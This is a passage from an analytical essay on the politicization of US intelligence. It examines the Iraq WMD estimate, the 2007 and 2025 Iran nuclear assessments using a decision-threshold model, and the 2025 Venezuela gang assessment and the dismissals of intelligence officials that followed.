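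Jervis's comparison with al-Qaeda is strong evidence against crude pressure, but weaker evidence against the kind Pillar describes. The administration's view on al-Qaeda contradicted what many analysts already believed, so they noticed the pressure and resisted it. On weapons, analysts and the administration agreed from the start, so there was nothing to resist. A climate like the one Pillar describes would keep analysts from reconsidering that view. United Nations inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and found no active programs, even at a site the estimate had named, but many analysts did not regard this as significant.

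In 1997 the agencies' joint nuclear committee had seen no firm evidence that Iraq was rebuilding its program. The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) compares the October estimate with earlier ones and concludes that the shift between them "suggests, but does not prove" undue influence from policymakers. New purchases, such as the tubes, and the fear of missing another attack after September 11 each explain part of the shift.

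The political scientist Joshua Rovner argues in *Fixing the Facts* (2011) that leaders usually have little reason to interfere with intelligence, because they can ignore it. They begin to pressure analysts when they have publicly committed themselves to a policy that faces serious opposition at home, because the intelligence agencies' agreement then helps them win the argument. He contrasts two episodes from the Vietnam War. In 1964, President Johnson's officials disregarded a CIA paper that doubted the domino theory, the idea that one country's fall to communism would bring down its neighbors. In 1967, with support for the war falling, they pressed the agency to accept the military's low count of enemy forces. On Rovner's reading, the Bush administration went from ignoring intelligence to pressuring analysts in the late summer of 2002, when it had to persuade Congress and the public.

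This explains the timing, but it does not show that the pressure changed what analysts believed, and the interviews suggest that it mostly did not. The most defensible reading combines the three explanations. Analysts made the error themselves, for the reasons Jervis gives. The political climate made them more confident in their judgment and less willing to reconsider it, and the administration's need for public support turned a hedged judgment into an unqualified one.

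Davis wrote *Tensions in Analyst-Policymaker Relations* (2003) two months before the invasion, prompted by the quarrel over Iraq and al-Qaeda. The paper mostly defends officials who question analysts hard, but it counts an assessment as politicized if a "conspicuous, even if unmotivated" disregard for sound method distorts it as deliberate slanting would. The inquiries did not use this definition. The October estimate arguably meets it, although nobody ordered anyone to change the text.

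### The Pentagon does its own analysis

The rule against analysts making policy has no counterpart that forbids policy officials to analyze intelligence. After September 11, the Pentagon's policy office, under Douglas Feith, set up a small team to study links between terrorist groups and their state sponsors. According to one of the team's first members, Feith and Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld were dissatisfied with the intelligence agencies' work on the subject.

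An analyst on loan to Feith's office from the Defense Intelligence Agency reviewed the CIA's June 2002 paper. She praised its evidence but wrote that the CIA's interpretation "ought to be ignored". Her work and the team's went into a briefing that claimed more than a decade of contacts between Iraq and al-Qaeda, including an April 2001 meeting in Prague between one of the September 11 hijackers and an Iraqi intelligence officer. The agencies doubted that the meeting took place. Rumsfeld saw the briefing in early August and Tenet saw it on August 15. The briefers removed a slide criticizing the agencies' methods before Tenet's session and put it back on September 16, when they briefed the deputy national security adviser and Cheney's chief of staff. Tenet learned of that last briefing only in March 2004.

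Five days after Tenet's briefing, two of Feith's staff joined a meeting where the agencies' analysts were working on their next paper about Iraq and terrorism. People at the meeting told the Senate committee that their attendance was unusual, but that the visitors followed the normal rules and did not change the paper's judgments. The analysts invited the woman on loan to write footnotes recording her disagreements. She refused because she was now "an employee in Policy, not wearing an intelligence hat". Yet a few weeks later she helped brief the White House on an intelligence question without the agencies knowing.

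In February 2007, the Pentagon's inspector general found that Feith's office had produced and distributed "alternative intelligence assessments", some of which contradicted the agencies' consensus. He considered this legal and authorized but inappropriate, because the briefings were intelligence products and did not clearly show where they departed from the consensus. Feith rejected the finding and said his staff had only been criticizing the CIA's work, as policy officials should.

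Feith's defense is partly right. Officials are entitled to challenge analysts, and as Davis explained, they have reason to pursue possibilities that analysts dismiss. An analyst who gives an event a one in four chance calls it unlikely and moves on, but an official responsible for preventing it may want to keep looking. The ombudsman also heard from CIA staff who thought the agency's first answers on al-Qaeda had been "reflexive, pat and inadequate". But Feith's defense fails for the September briefing at the White House. Criticism improves analysis when analysts can hear and answer it, and they could not hear or answer the criticism made at that briefing.

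### The warnings about the aftermath

In January 2003 the National Intelligence Council finished two assessments of what might follow Saddam's fall, one on Iraq itself and one on the region. Pillar, who oversaw the work, wrote in 2006 that the analysts had done it on their own initiative. The Senate committee published much of the text in 2007. The analysts expected building a democracy to be long, difficult and probably turbulent. They saw a significant chance that groups in Iraq's deeply divided society would fight one another unless an occupying force prevented it. They also warned that remnants of the old regime might join with terrorists or wage guerrilla war, and that al-Qaeda would probably try to exploit the occupation.

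These were conditional forecasts of the kind the rule encourages, and they were far better than the estimate on weapons, but they had little visible effect. The committee found in its 2008 report that officials' public statements about postwar Iraq had not reflected the analysts' concerns. Richard Kerr, a former deputy director of Central Intelligence, led a review for the CIA that called it ironic that policymakers had been receptive to the technical analysis of weapons, which was wrong, and had paid little attention to the political analysis, which was right. Rovner's theory would predict this, since the weapons estimate helped the administration make its case and the January papers did not. Sherman Kent held that a warning counts only if the official believes it and acts, and the January papers did not meet that standard.

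It happened again the following year. Robert Hutchings, who then chaired the council, recalls telling officials that the insurgency was deepening and that the occupation was the cause. By his account, policymakers were unwilling to listen to conclusions "so contrary to their hopes and expectations". He held himself accountable for honest analysis but not for the war, because he had no say in it. Roger Pielke, a scholar of science policy, quotes him in *The Politicization of Intelligence, Part 2* (The Honest Broker, 2025).

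### What a ban on recommendations could reach

Advice to invade would have given readers another reason to discount the estimate, and it would have given the analysts a policy to defend as well as a judgment. The rule against recommending policy prevented that, but the analysts still had reason to defend their judgment. The CIA did not withdraw Curveball's reports until May 2004, a year after the invasion, and two analysts who pressed for reassessments in late 2003 told the commission that they had to leave the weapons center.

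The rule against recommending policy could not have corrected the assumption that Saddam still had weapons, or made anyone examine Curveball more closely. Other rules address those faults, chiefly the tradecraft standards in Directive 203, which followed in 2007. The public paper is a borderline case. It complied with the narrow rule because it recommended nothing, but officials had ordered it while they were making a case for war. The directive's wider ban on analysis shaped for advocacy would apply to such a paper if someone were willing to invoke it.

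No rule about what analysts write could have made officials read the January papers. The ban may even have weakened the papers slightly. Pillar believed that if the analysis on Iraq as a whole had a policy implication, it was to avoid war, or else to prepare for a messy aftermath, but no analyst could advise the president to do either. A plain recommendation against war might have been harder to overlook. But officials could easily have dismissed it as the view of people who opposed the policy, and it would have come from the same agencies that had just declared that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons.

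Even under Kent's version of the rule, analysts could have compared an invasion with continued inspections and sanctions, and set out the likely results of each, if an official had asked. That would have been more useful than either silence or advice. But Pillar says the administration first asked him for any assessment of Iraq a year into the war. Kendall had predicted this difficulty in 1949.

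## Iran, 2007 and 2025: when an assessment settles a decision and when it is set aside

American intelligence agencies gave two presidents much the same assessment of Iran and made no recommendation to either. They said Iran had stopped work on a nuclear weapon in 2003 and had apparently not resumed, but was still enriching uranium, which it would need for a bomb. George W. Bush wrote that the 2007 assessment tied his hands. Donald Trump called the 2025 assessment wrong and bombed Iran the next day.

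### The estimate and its footnote

The National Intelligence Council decided in late 2006 to update its work on Iran. Congress then required an estimate by law, because some members feared that the administration was preparing for war. By June 2007 the analysts had a nearly final draft, which largely repeated their 2005 judgment that Iran was seeking nuclear weapons. Then new intelligence arrived. They stopped, checked it against the old reporting, considered whether Iran had planted it, and wrote an annex of rival explanations. The finished estimate ran to 140 pages, with about 1,500 source notes. This account comes from *CIA Support to Policymakers* (2013), a case study that Gregory Treverton, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, wrote for the CIA's history center.

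The heads of the agencies approved the estimate on November 27 and decided to keep all of it secret. Bush overruled them within a week, and the key judgments were published on December 3 as ODNI's *Iran* (2007). The analysts first judged with high confidence that "in fall 2003, Tehran halted its nuclear weapons program". In the same sentence, they added with moderate-to-high confidence that Iran was at least keeping open the option to develop nuclear weapons. A footnote defined "nuclear weapons program" as weapon design, weaponization and secret work on uranium, excluding Iran's declared civil enrichment.

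American policy was mainly about the declared enrichment. A bomb needs a working device and enough fissile material, and the material takes longer. The same centrifuges can make fuel for a power station or, with further enrichment, uranium for a weapon. The UN Security Council had demanded in 2006 that Iran stop, and had imposed sanctions when it did not. Iran kept adding centrifuges, and the analysts thought it would probably be able to make enough uranium for a weapon sometime between 2010 and 2015. In 2005 they had thought a weapon unlikely before the early to mid-2010s. So they had reversed their view of one part of Iran's effort, but their forecast of when it could have a bomb had hardly changed.

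Someone who read only the opening clause would probably have concluded that Iran had given up seeking nuclear weapons. The "high confidence" applied mainly to the past. The analysts had only moderate confidence that Iran had not restarted the program by mid-2007, and the Energy Department and the council itself had only moderate confidence that the halt covered the entire program. Treverton points out that the key judgments never mention that the supply of fissile material would determine how soon Iran could build a weapon.

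The order of the judgments followed from a rule meant to improve analysis. Directive 203, then five months old, required analysts to draw attention to changed judgments, and the halt in weapons work was the biggest change. But it was not the most important fact for an official deciding what to do about Iran. The analysts could have presented the same judgments and produced a very different headline by writing first that Iran was still enriching uranium, might have enough for a bomb by 2010 to 2015, and had stopped its weapons work in 2003.

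### What it did to Bush's options

In October 2007, Bush said that people "interested in avoiding World War III" should work to keep Iran from learning how to make a bomb. The day after the estimate's release, he told reporters that "nothing's changed" and that the estimate was an opportunity to rally other countries against Iran, according to MPR News' *President Bush* (2007).

Bush was gloomier in his memoir, *Decision Points*. He wrote that the estimate "tied my hands on the military side", a passage quoted in Common Dreams' *Warmonger* (2010). He also recalled that momentum for new sanctions had faded among the Europeans, Russians and Chinese. Bruce Riedel, a former CIA officer, had told NPR Illinois (2007) that Russia and China would ask why they needed to sanction a country that, by America's own account, had no active weapons program. The analysts had attributed Iran's 2003 halt to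 its weapons program mainly to international pressure, and publishing their conclusion reduced that pressure.

The effect on sanctions was brief. The Security Council adopted a third round in March 2008. That month the Israeli analyst Ephraim Kam, in *The Devaluation of the National Intelligence Estimate of the Iranian Threat* (2008), judged that criticism of the estimate and a more balanced later report by the Director of National Intelligence had loosened the constraints. The effect on the military option is harder to measure, because nobody can know whether Bush would have ordered strikes without the estimate.

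The estimate does not seem to have changed Bush's mind. When Fox News asked him in January 2008 whether he believed it, he shrugged and said the analysts were "very sincere in their analysis". KPBS (2008) described him as coming close to disagreeing with it. If the estimate constrained him, it was because other people believed it. He would have had to explain an attack to Congress and to allies who had read the estimate's first sentence and remembered Iraq.

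### The decision threshold

Some simple arithmetic shows how an assessment can reverse a decision when nobody has recommended anything. Suppose that a military strike costs C whether or not the threat turns out to be real, counting deaths, money, retaliation and damaged alliances. If the threat is real and the official does nothing, the loss is L, and a strike would avoid all of it. Let p be the probability that the threat is real. Waiting then has an expected loss of p × L, while striking costs C, so the official does better to strike when

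p × L > C, or equivalently p > C / L.

The ratio C / L is the decision threshold. With a cost of 20 and an avoidable loss of 100, it is 20 percent.

| Probability that the threat is real | Expected loss from waiting | Cost of striking | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30 | 20 | Strike |
| 22% | 22 | 20 | Strike |
| 18% | 18 | 20 | Wait |
| 10% | 10 | 20 | Wait |

The decision reverses if the analysts lower their figure from 30 to 10 percent, but not if they lower it from 90 to 30 percent, a drop three times as large. How much an assessment influences a decision therefore depends on the official's threshold, which analysts may not know.

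The official judges how bad the cost and the loss would be, and the analyst supplies the probability. The two roles overlap somewhat, because analysts also help estimate what a strike would achieve. If a strike would prevent only half the loss, L falls to 50 and the threshold rises to 40 percent, and a 30 percent chance of the threat no longer justifies a strike.

Bush did not decide by formula, and the key judgments put no percentage on the threat, but the formula shows why the footnote mattered. In 2007, p fell steeply if it meant the probability that Iran was then working on a weapon, but hardly changed if it meant the probability that Iran would have enough uranium for a bomb by 2015. An official could therefore drop the idea of a strike under the first definition and keep it under the second.

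Probability terms can mislead in the same way. Under the current Directive 203, a 30 percent threat is "unlikely" and a 10 percent threat is "very unlikely". Both sound reassuring, but an official who would act on any threat above 20 percent should act on the first. Stephen Hadley, Bush's national security adviser, suggested to Treverton that analysts tie their statements of uncertainty to consequences. They might draw a pie chart of everything Washington wanted to know about Iran, with each slice sized by its importance. Enrichment would have had a bigger slice than weapons work. This would have corrected the emphasis of the 2007 estimate, but analysts would have had to decide how much each question mattered to the United States, which is largely the official's job.

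Suppose the analyst knows that the threshold is 20 percent, honestly puts the threat at 22 percent, and opposes a strike. Writing 18 percent instead would stop it. A reviewer would be unlikely to notice, since evidence about a secret program is rarely good enough to tell 22 percent from 18. An analyst who did not know the threshold would not know how far to shade the figure, or whether shading it would make any difference. Analysts who work closely with officials, as Robert Gates wanted, are more useful, but they also learn where the thresholds are.

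By the official's own estimates, the false figure does modest harm, since it leads the official to wait, with an expected loss of 22, rather than strike, with a loss of 20. The greater harm is that the analyst has overridden the official's judgment of how serious those losses are. Writing 18 percent has the same result as persuading the official that a 22 percent threat does not justify a strike. But an open recommendation is more honest than an altered probability in this respect, because the official can argue with it.

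But an analyst can know what effect a number will have without choosing it for that effect. An analyst who believes the figure is 10 percent, and writes 10 percent knowing that it will stop a strike, influences the decision as much as any advocate could and has done nothing wrong. If the official's threshold for a strike were 5 percent, the honest analyst would still write 10, even though that would lead to a strike, while an advocate trying to prevent one would write a lower number.

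### Policy advocacy in disguise?

Outsiders usually cannot run that test, so suspicion is easy to voice. In an article quoted by the blog Pundita (2007), John Bolton, Bush's former ambassador to the United Nations, wrote that former State Department officials with a benign view of Iran had "recycled" their old policy biases as intelligence. A longtime aide to Vice President Cheney told the Wall Street Journal that the authors "knew how to pull the rug out from under us". Bush wrote that he hoped the analysts had not been trying to influence policy, and wondered whether they had overcorrected for Iraq.

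The history of the draft is strong evidence that the analysts were not deliberately advocating a policy. In June, with war already under discussion, the council was ready to report that Iran sought nuclear weapons. Analysts determined to prevent a war would hardly have drafted that, and the council changed the finding only after the evidence changed. Michael Hayden, who then ran the CIA, recalled having the two main officials behind the estimate in his office for several afternoons and telling them, "Prove it!" By his account, they did. Intelligence chiefs repeated the main findings through early 2012, and Thomas Fingar, who had chaired the council, wrote in *2007 Iran Nuclear NIE*, twelve years after the estimate, that later reviews had confirmed them several times. That accuracy is some evidence against slant, because slant usually produces errors, though analysts can also reach a correct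 judgment for bad reasons.

Fingar also pointed out that he and his colleagues had not expected the summary to be published. In an interview with the Council on Foreign Relations (Fingar and Bruno, *Fingar*), he said that the full estimate dealt at length with enrichment and missiles, which critics accused it of ignoring. If he had expected publication, he said, he would have kept the judgments but framed them differently, reminding readers that Iran was still producing fissile material.

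That answers the charge of advocacy better than it answers Bolton's other question, which was why the estimate opened with that sentence if it was not the most important point. Treverton calls Bolton's critique "overheated but not wrong". He finds it hard to believe that nobody foresaw how the opening clause would affect Congress, even if the estimate stayed classified. Hadley called the affair a Greek tragedy. Congress already knew the 2005 judgment, so hiding the new one or rewriting it for the public, as the CIA had done with its Iraq paper, would have looked like manipulation.

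Arms Control Wonk's *Fingar on the 2007 Iran NIE* (2009) quotes a lecture from that year in which Fingar said the estimate was meant to tell officials that time was short but there seemed to be "a diplomatic or non-military option". That message is closer to advice than anything in the key judgments, where the analysts wrote only that some mixture of pressure and opportunities might persuade Iran to extend the halt, and that they could not easily specify the mixture. It is still opportunity analysis, since it identifies an opening and leaves officials free to ignore it, but it favored one side of the argument in Washington. Analysts who believe diplomacy could work have to be able to report that, even though officials who want to bomb will hear it as advice.

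### The president disagrees

In March 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, told the Senate intelligence committee that the agencies still judged that Iran "is not building a nuclear weapon" and that its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not reauthorized the weapons program he suspended in 2003. In that statement, *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement for the SSCI As Prepared* (2025), she also warned that Iran's stock of enriched uranium was unprecedented for a country without nuclear weapons, and that Iranians were discussing such weapons in public more openly than before.

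Iran was much closer to a bomb in 2025 than in 2007. General Michael Kurilla, the American commander in the Middle East, told senators on June 10 that Iran had over 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent. If it chose to, Iran could make enough weapons-grade uranium (about 90 percent) for a first bomb in roughly a week. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association told FactCheck.org that building even a crude device would take several more months (*Trump, Gabbard Comments on Iran Nuclear Capability*, 2025).

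Israel began bombing Iran on June 13. Four days later a reporter reminded Trump of Gabbard's testimony, and he replied, "I don't care what she said." He thought Iran had been very close to having a weapon. On June 20 another reporter raised the agencies' view, and Trump said that both the agencies and Gabbard were wrong. American aircraft struck three Iranian nuclear sites the next day (CBS News, *Trump says intelligence director Tulsi Gabbard is "wrong" about Iran's nuclear program*).

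Gabbard said the media had taken her testimony out of context, and that Iran could produce a weapon "within weeks to months" if it decided to finish one. Her office called her statements and the president's "congruent". They were, up to a point, because a country can be close to having a bomb without having decided to build one. An expert quoted by PolitiFact said both statements could be true but gave very different pictures of the urgency.

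Trump therefore did not need to call the assessment wrong. He could have accepted that Iran was not building a weapon and still thought the chance that it would start soon was high enough to justify a strike. An official who regards an Iranian bomb as a catastrophe and a strike as fairly low-risk will set a low threshold for that chance. CBS News' sources described reasoning much like this. They said Trump had heard the risks and benefits of bombing Fordo, the most protected site, and considered it necessary because Iran could produce weapons in a relatively short time. He had the right as president to choose that threshold, but calling the agencies wrong was a factual claim, and he offered the reporters no evidence for it. Vice President JD Vance argued that a lot had changed since March, but according to Kimball, the agencies still believed in June that Iran had not decided to build a weapon.

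### The official accounts of 2026

After the strikes, the dispute shifted to how much of Iran's nuclear program was left. Trump said the bombing had "obliterated" it, but a preliminary assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency appeared to undercut that claim. The administration removed the agency's director that August. On February 28, 2026, the United States went to war with Iran again. According to TIME (2026), Trump told congressional leaders on March 4 that Iran would otherwise have had a nuclear weapon within two weeks.

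That month the agencies and their director gave Congress three accounts of what Iran had been doing before the war:

- In the written annual assessment, ODNI (2026) described Iran as "intending to try to recover" from the damage to its nuclear facilities.
- In her written statement to the Senate for March 18, Gabbard (2026) agreed that the 2025 strikes had obliterated Iran's enrichment program, and added that Iran had made "no efforts" since then to rebuild its enrichment capability.
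- In her spoken statement to the House a day later, *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to HPSCI* (2026), she said Iran "was trying to recover" and had kept the intention to rebuild enrichment. The "no efforts" line was gone.

The first two are compatible, because Iran could have intended to rebuild without having begun. The second and third are hard to reconcile unless Iran was repairing other nuclear facilities and leaving enrichment alone. None of them supports the claim that Iran was two weeks from a weapon.

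Gabbard also left out the "no efforts" passage when she spoke to the Senate. Senator Mark Warner asked why, and she said time was running long. He accused her of omitting "the parts that contradict the president", according to Nextgov's *Annual intelligence assessment doesn’t address foreign threats to US elections* (2026).

At the same hearing Senator Jon Ossoff asked whether the agencies had assessed that Iran posed an imminent nuclear threat. Gabbard answered that only the president could determine what counted as one, and Ossoff replied that this was precisely her responsibility, as ABC News (2026) reported. Both had a point, because "imminent" combines two judgments. Analysts assess how soon Iran could have a weapon and how likely it was to build one, and the president decides whether the answer justifies war. But when Representative Jimmy Gomez asked the next day whether Iran had been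 weeks away, which was purely a question of fact, she declined to answer that as well. An intelligence chief can misuse deference to the president in this way to avoid giving assessments as well as advice.

Trump has also set aside intelligence that gave reason for caution about a deal. In June 2026 the CIA's director told him and other senior officials that intelligence showed Iran was unwilling to make nuclear concessions, and Trump announced an agreement with Tehran anyway, according to an Axios report carried in The Jerusalem Post's *Iran unwilling to make nuclear concessions, CIA director warns, citing US intelligence*. By late August Iran was blocking inspections, and the head of the UN's nuclear agency said the country still had "many capabilities", as Jacob Gardenswartz reported in *Nuclear watchdog chief warns Iran maintains ‘many capabilities’* (2026).

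### Why only one president felt bound

Since neither set of analysts gave advice, the rule cannot explain why their work had such different effects. Bush's position in 2007 explains more, because he was asking Russia and China to support sanctions and, after Iraq, could not easily ask anyone to trust him over his own agencies. Trump needed no foreign votes for a single night of bombing, and Israel was already at war with Iran. The 2007 judgment was also news because it reversed an earlier one, while in 2025 Gabbard was repeating an old position. By 2025 a president could also cite Iran's uranium as a serious argument for acting even if the agencies were right. Two cases are too few to tell how much each of these differences mattered.

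The two cases show that an assessment can limit an official who privately doubts it, but may not limit one who is willing to reject it in public. The rule against recommending policy allows both responses. It works best when officials make clear what they are disagreeing with. Bush mostly did not dispute the finding and argued that Iran was dangerous anyway, so his critics could argue with him about enrichment and the consequences of war. Trump disputed the finding, and his intelligence director then said that she and Trump agreed, which made it hard to tell whether the dispute was about Iran's program or about how much risk to accept.

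Gomez asked Gabbard why the agencies had a job if the president could ignore them. One reason is that they also inform Congress. Warner could ask about the missing passage because it was in the written statement the committee had.

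## Venezuela, 2025: the gang assessment and the firings that followed

Gabbard dismissed the two officials who ran the National Intelligence Council a month before Trump called his agencies wrong about Iran. The council had contradicted Trump about a Venezuelan gang, Tren de Aragua. Its analysts had made no recommendations, and they had studied the subject only because the White House asked them to.

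### A question that came from a statute

Stephen Miller, the White House deputy chief of staff, wanted to know whether Venezuela's government had directed the gang to invade the United States. Julia Curlee, a CIA analyst then running intelligence programs on the National Security Council staff, sent the question to the National Intelligence Council in January 2025, days after Trump took office. In *What They Want to Hear*, Curlee (2026) recalls that the question matched the Alien Enemies Act of 1798 almost word for word. The law lets the government summarily deport an enemy nation's citizens during a declared war or an invasion. The government had last used it during the Second World War.

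The answer mattered more than usual because Congress had set the condition in the statute. An official considering a strike on Iran, by contrast, can decide how much risk is too much. On its face, the act requires a link to a foreign state, however dangerous the gang may be. A finding of no such link would cast doubt on the legal basis for the deportations, whatever the analysts thought of the policy, but officials could still look for another legal authority.

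On February 26 the council answered that the Venezuelan government of President Nicolás Maduro was not directing the gang. On March 15 Trump signed a proclamation declaring that the gang was acting "at the direction, clandestine or otherwise, of the Maduro regime". The administration flew several planeloads of alleged members out of the country, many of them to a prison in El Salvador, before courts blocked further use of the act that spring.

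### The assessment and the FBI's dissent

The National Intelligence Council revised its paper in April, and the second version is public as *Venezuela* (2025). The analysts described small, loosely organized cells spread over at least seven countries, some of which had no tie to the gang's leaders and used its name for the reputation. They thought it highly unlikely that such a group coordinated large-scale migrant smuggling. They judged that Maduro's government probably had no policy of cooperating with the gang and was not directing its movement to the United States or its operations there.

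Their reasons included a 2023 operation in which Venezuelan forces cleared the gang out of the prison it used as a base, although its leaders escaped, possibly with help from low-level officials. The agencies had also found none of the communications or payments they would expect to see if Caracas were giving orders. In *What's Normal—and What's Not—About ODNI's Request to Revise the NIC's Intelligence Assessment*, Emily Harding of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, notes that the analysts compared the gang with armed groups that Caracas does direct. They also named signs that would change their minds, such as weapons transfers. These analysts had asked what evidence they should expect to find, which Jervis had faulted the Iraq analysts for never doing.

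The FBI partly dissented. Its analysts accepted the main judgment but thought that some Venezuelan officials helped gang members migrate and used them as proxies to destabilize other countries, including the United States. The bureau had made a stronger case in a January memo, described in the Miami Herald's *Venezuela weaponized Tren de Aragua gang to hurt the U.S*. The bureau's evidence came largely from interviews with migrants in American custody. The other agencies knew about the interviews and mostly discounted them, because detainees had reasons to say incriminating things. The council explained this disagreement in half a page, so its readers could see who dissented and why, unlike readers of the public paper on Iraq. The dissent came closest to supporting the proclamation, but it wasn't enough because it concerned some officials rather than the government as a whole.

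### The request for a rewrite

The New York Times reported the existence of the February assessment on March 20, and the Justice Department announced a criminal leak investigation the next day. On March 24 Joe Kent, Gabbard's acting chief of staff, sent the article to Michael Collins, the council's acting chair, and several others, and told them to "rethink" the assessment. He wanted a new one by the end of the week that reflected "basic common sense". He wrote that flooding the country with migrants was the act of a hostile nation even if Venezuela's government was not specifically "tasking or enabling" the gang. Savage, Barnes and Haberman described the emails in the New York Times in May 2025 and took this as an apparent concession that Trump's claim might be doubtful.

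On April 3 Joe Kent said the paper needed rewriting "so this document is not used against the DNI or POTUS", meaning Gabbard and the president. He suggested saying outright that the gang's leaders had sanctuary in Venezuela, and only then giving the context about their relationship with the government. This request was partly about order, and the 2007 Iran estimate had shown how much order can matter. He also wanted more about the Biden administration's border policies, which in his view had given the gang all the logistical help it needed. Adding that would have brought the analysts close to criticizing an American policy, which they are supposed to avoid. Kent acknowledged that some might see the request as political, but said it was not.

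Collins agreed to produce a new assessment and accepted some of the edits, but the main judgment stayed the same. The analysts also rejected Joe Kent's premise, writing that Venezuelans were leaving voluntarily to escape political instability and a collapsing economy. Kent was still happy with the result and ordered it declassified. On May 5, the Director's office released it to a press-freedom group that had requested it.

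Officials often ask analysts to look again, and Harding of CSIS considers this healthy. A month had passed since the first assessment, and on the most generous reading, Joe Kent wanted the analysts to consider new interviews with detained migrants. Harding thinks a request becomes improper when it comes with pressure for a particular outcome. An official can apply that pressure openly, by dictating a conclusion or editing the text to change it. They can also mock an analyst for missing something "obvious", keep the analyst out of a meeting, or hint that someone will lose their job.

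The March request was already doubtful by that test. An official who asks for "basic common sense" is telling analysts that the answer is obvious, and the passages that Savage and colleagues quote mention no new evidence. The April request is harder to defend because Joe Kent's stated reason was political protection. Harding said the email, if accurate, would probably be a "huge red flag" for intelligence professionals. It also meets the definition of politicization that Zulauf, a former ombuds for the agencies, uses in *Safeguarding Objectivity In Intelligence Analysis*. That definition includes any attempt by political appointees to change analysts' conclusions, "successful or not".

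### Two accounts of the dismissals

Gabbard dismissed Collins and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof, in mid-May. A spokesperson for her office said Gabbard was ending the "weaponization and politicization" of intelligence, according to Defense One's *US spy chief fires intelligence leaders who disputed Trump’s Venezuela-gang claims*. Her deputy chief of staff called the pair "Biden holdovers" who had politicized their work. In late April, Gabbard had asked the Justice Department to investigate leaks, and her office said those inquiries were continuing.

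Critics say she removed two career officials over an unwelcome finding. Senator Warner accused her of "purging intelligence officials" over a politically inconvenient report. Jonathan Panikoff, who had worked with both officials on the council, described Collins as a consummate professional with thirty years' service and Langan-Riekhof as an unusually gifted analyst.

Defense One reports no evidence connecting either official with a leak and no example of analysis they had slanted, and the emails show political pressure coming from Gabbard's own staff. Her account is still conceivable. Zulauf's definition also covers analysts who shade their work to oppose a policy, and an official who leaks a secret assessment to stop deportations is engaging in advocacy, even if the assessment is entirely true. Some conservatives thought the assessment was slanted, as in the American Spectator's *US Intelligence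 Downplays Maduro Partnership With Tren De Aragua*, although the analysts had written that the government probably sometimes tolerated the gang and that some officials might cooperate with it for money.

Gabbard did not dismiss anyone when the council delivered its finding in February, and her chief of staff was pleased with the April version. She acted after the assessment was published and had become a legal and political problem for the administration, which suggests a more specific motive than either side gave. Curlee writes that Collins held firm and that Gabbard had him walked out of the building. Collins did hold firm on the main judgment, but Curlee leaves out the edits he accepted. She also has a personal stake because she lost her own job under the same administration, as she discussed in PBS's *Ousted transgender CIA officer warns White House politics undermining U.S. intelligence*.

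In August 2025, Gabbard gave a broader justification for her changes (ODNI, 2025). She described "deep state" officials as people who believe their views matter more than those of elected leaders. Armstrong had used nearly the same democratic argument to explain why analysts should leave policy to officials. That argument supports removing an analyst for obstructing a president's choice of policy, but not for a factual finding, because winning an election gives a president no special knowledge of who commands a gang.

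### The analysts' position by late 2026

Gabbard resigned in June 2026. Her office had shrunk from a little over 2,000 people at the start of Trump's second term to about 1,300 when she left, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *New acting intel czar Bill Pulte starts trimming staff as Trump urged*. Her temporary successor, Bill Pulte, was a housing regulator with no intelligence experience, and he immediately began removing more staff. *Gradually, and Then Suddenly* (Curlee and Feinberg, 2026) reports that he dismissed at least 21 career staff from the National Intelligence Council. The Philadelphia Inquirer counted about 20 departures, including voluntary ones and some that began under Gabbard. Those who left included senior officers responsible for Russia, China and Europe.

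Senator Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the intelligence committee, denied that there were mass firings and said that 45 or 50 career officers were returning to their home agencies. Both descriptions can be true, because an analyst on loan from the CIA whom the director sends back still has a job but no longer works for the council.

The cuts alone are weak evidence of politicization. Cotton had long wanted a smaller office and had proposed capping its full-time staff at 650. John Sipher, a retired CIA officer who disliked how Pulte was making the cuts, had argued for dismantling the office.

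The evidence of damage to cooperation between the agencies is better. Banco and Landay (2026) reported in *US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say* that the CIA stopped co-writing assessments with the council in 2025, amid a feud between the agency and Gabbard's office. As a result, decision-makers received fewer reports combining the agencies' views, including on Iran. One official told the reporters that by November 2026 the CIA had resumed co-writing some assessments.

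It is harder to tell how far analysts are censoring themselves. Shane Harris reported in The Atlantic in July 2026 that, in the CIA ombudsman's annual survey of analysts, the share worried about political influence on their work has risen significantly since Trump returned to office. *Politicizing Intelligence* (Outside the Beltway, 2026) reproduces the passage. Harris relied on people who described the unpublished results to him, and he could not learn how many people had answered. The survey is voluntary, and worried analysts may be more likely to respond. Representative Jim Himes, a Democrat, has seen a separate, legally required survey of the intelligence workforce and says that employees began to feel "very real political pressure" in 2025. He also says there is evidence that analysts hesitate to write on controversial subjects, according to The Straits Times' *House Democrats to investigate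 Trump’s handling of US spy agencies* (2026). Himes is a partisan critic of the administration, but he is trying to declassify internal reporting that would let others check his claims.

Self-censorship can do more harm than a slanted paper because it leaves nothing to inspect. Suppose a certain kind of threat is real 30 percent of the time, and analysts normally detect and report every real one. An official who hears nothing can then safely assume there is no threat. Now suppose frightened analysts keep quiet about two real threats in three. Out of 100 cases, they give 10 warnings instead of 30, and the 90 cases without a warning include 20 real threats. The chance that a threat is real despite the lack of a warning is therefore 20 / 90, or 22 percent. An official with a decision threshold of 20 percent ought to act even without a warning, but would have no way of knowing that.

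Curlee believes that the 2026 war with Iran shows this happening, because the White House seemed surprised that Tehran would close the Strait of Hormuz. But in *After Good Faith*, Curlee (2026) notes that the Joint Chiefs of Staff had warned the president of this. At least on that point, the failure looks more like that of January 2003, when officials did not act on analysts' sound warning.

The White House has also bypassed the analysts. On July 16, 2026, Trump gave a televised address alleging that China interfered in the 2020 election, and his staff released raw intelligence reports to support it. The agencies had jointly concluded that Beijing did not try to affect the result. According to Curlee, one three-page CIA note in the release had no date, named office or description of its sources. Feith's team had likewise used selected reports to challenge the agencies' conclusions, but in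 private briefings.

### Whether staying out of policy protects analysts

Sherman Kent hoped that analysts who kept out of policy would keep their objectivity and their credibility. The Venezuela case mostly supports him on objectivity. The analysts held to their judgment through a politically motivated rewrite, and because they had recommended nothing, nobody could point to a policy they were defending. Although they had kept out of policy, the analysts lost their jobs while their assessment survived, as a former CIA manager wrote in Just Security's *When Intelligence Stops Bounding Uncertainty*.

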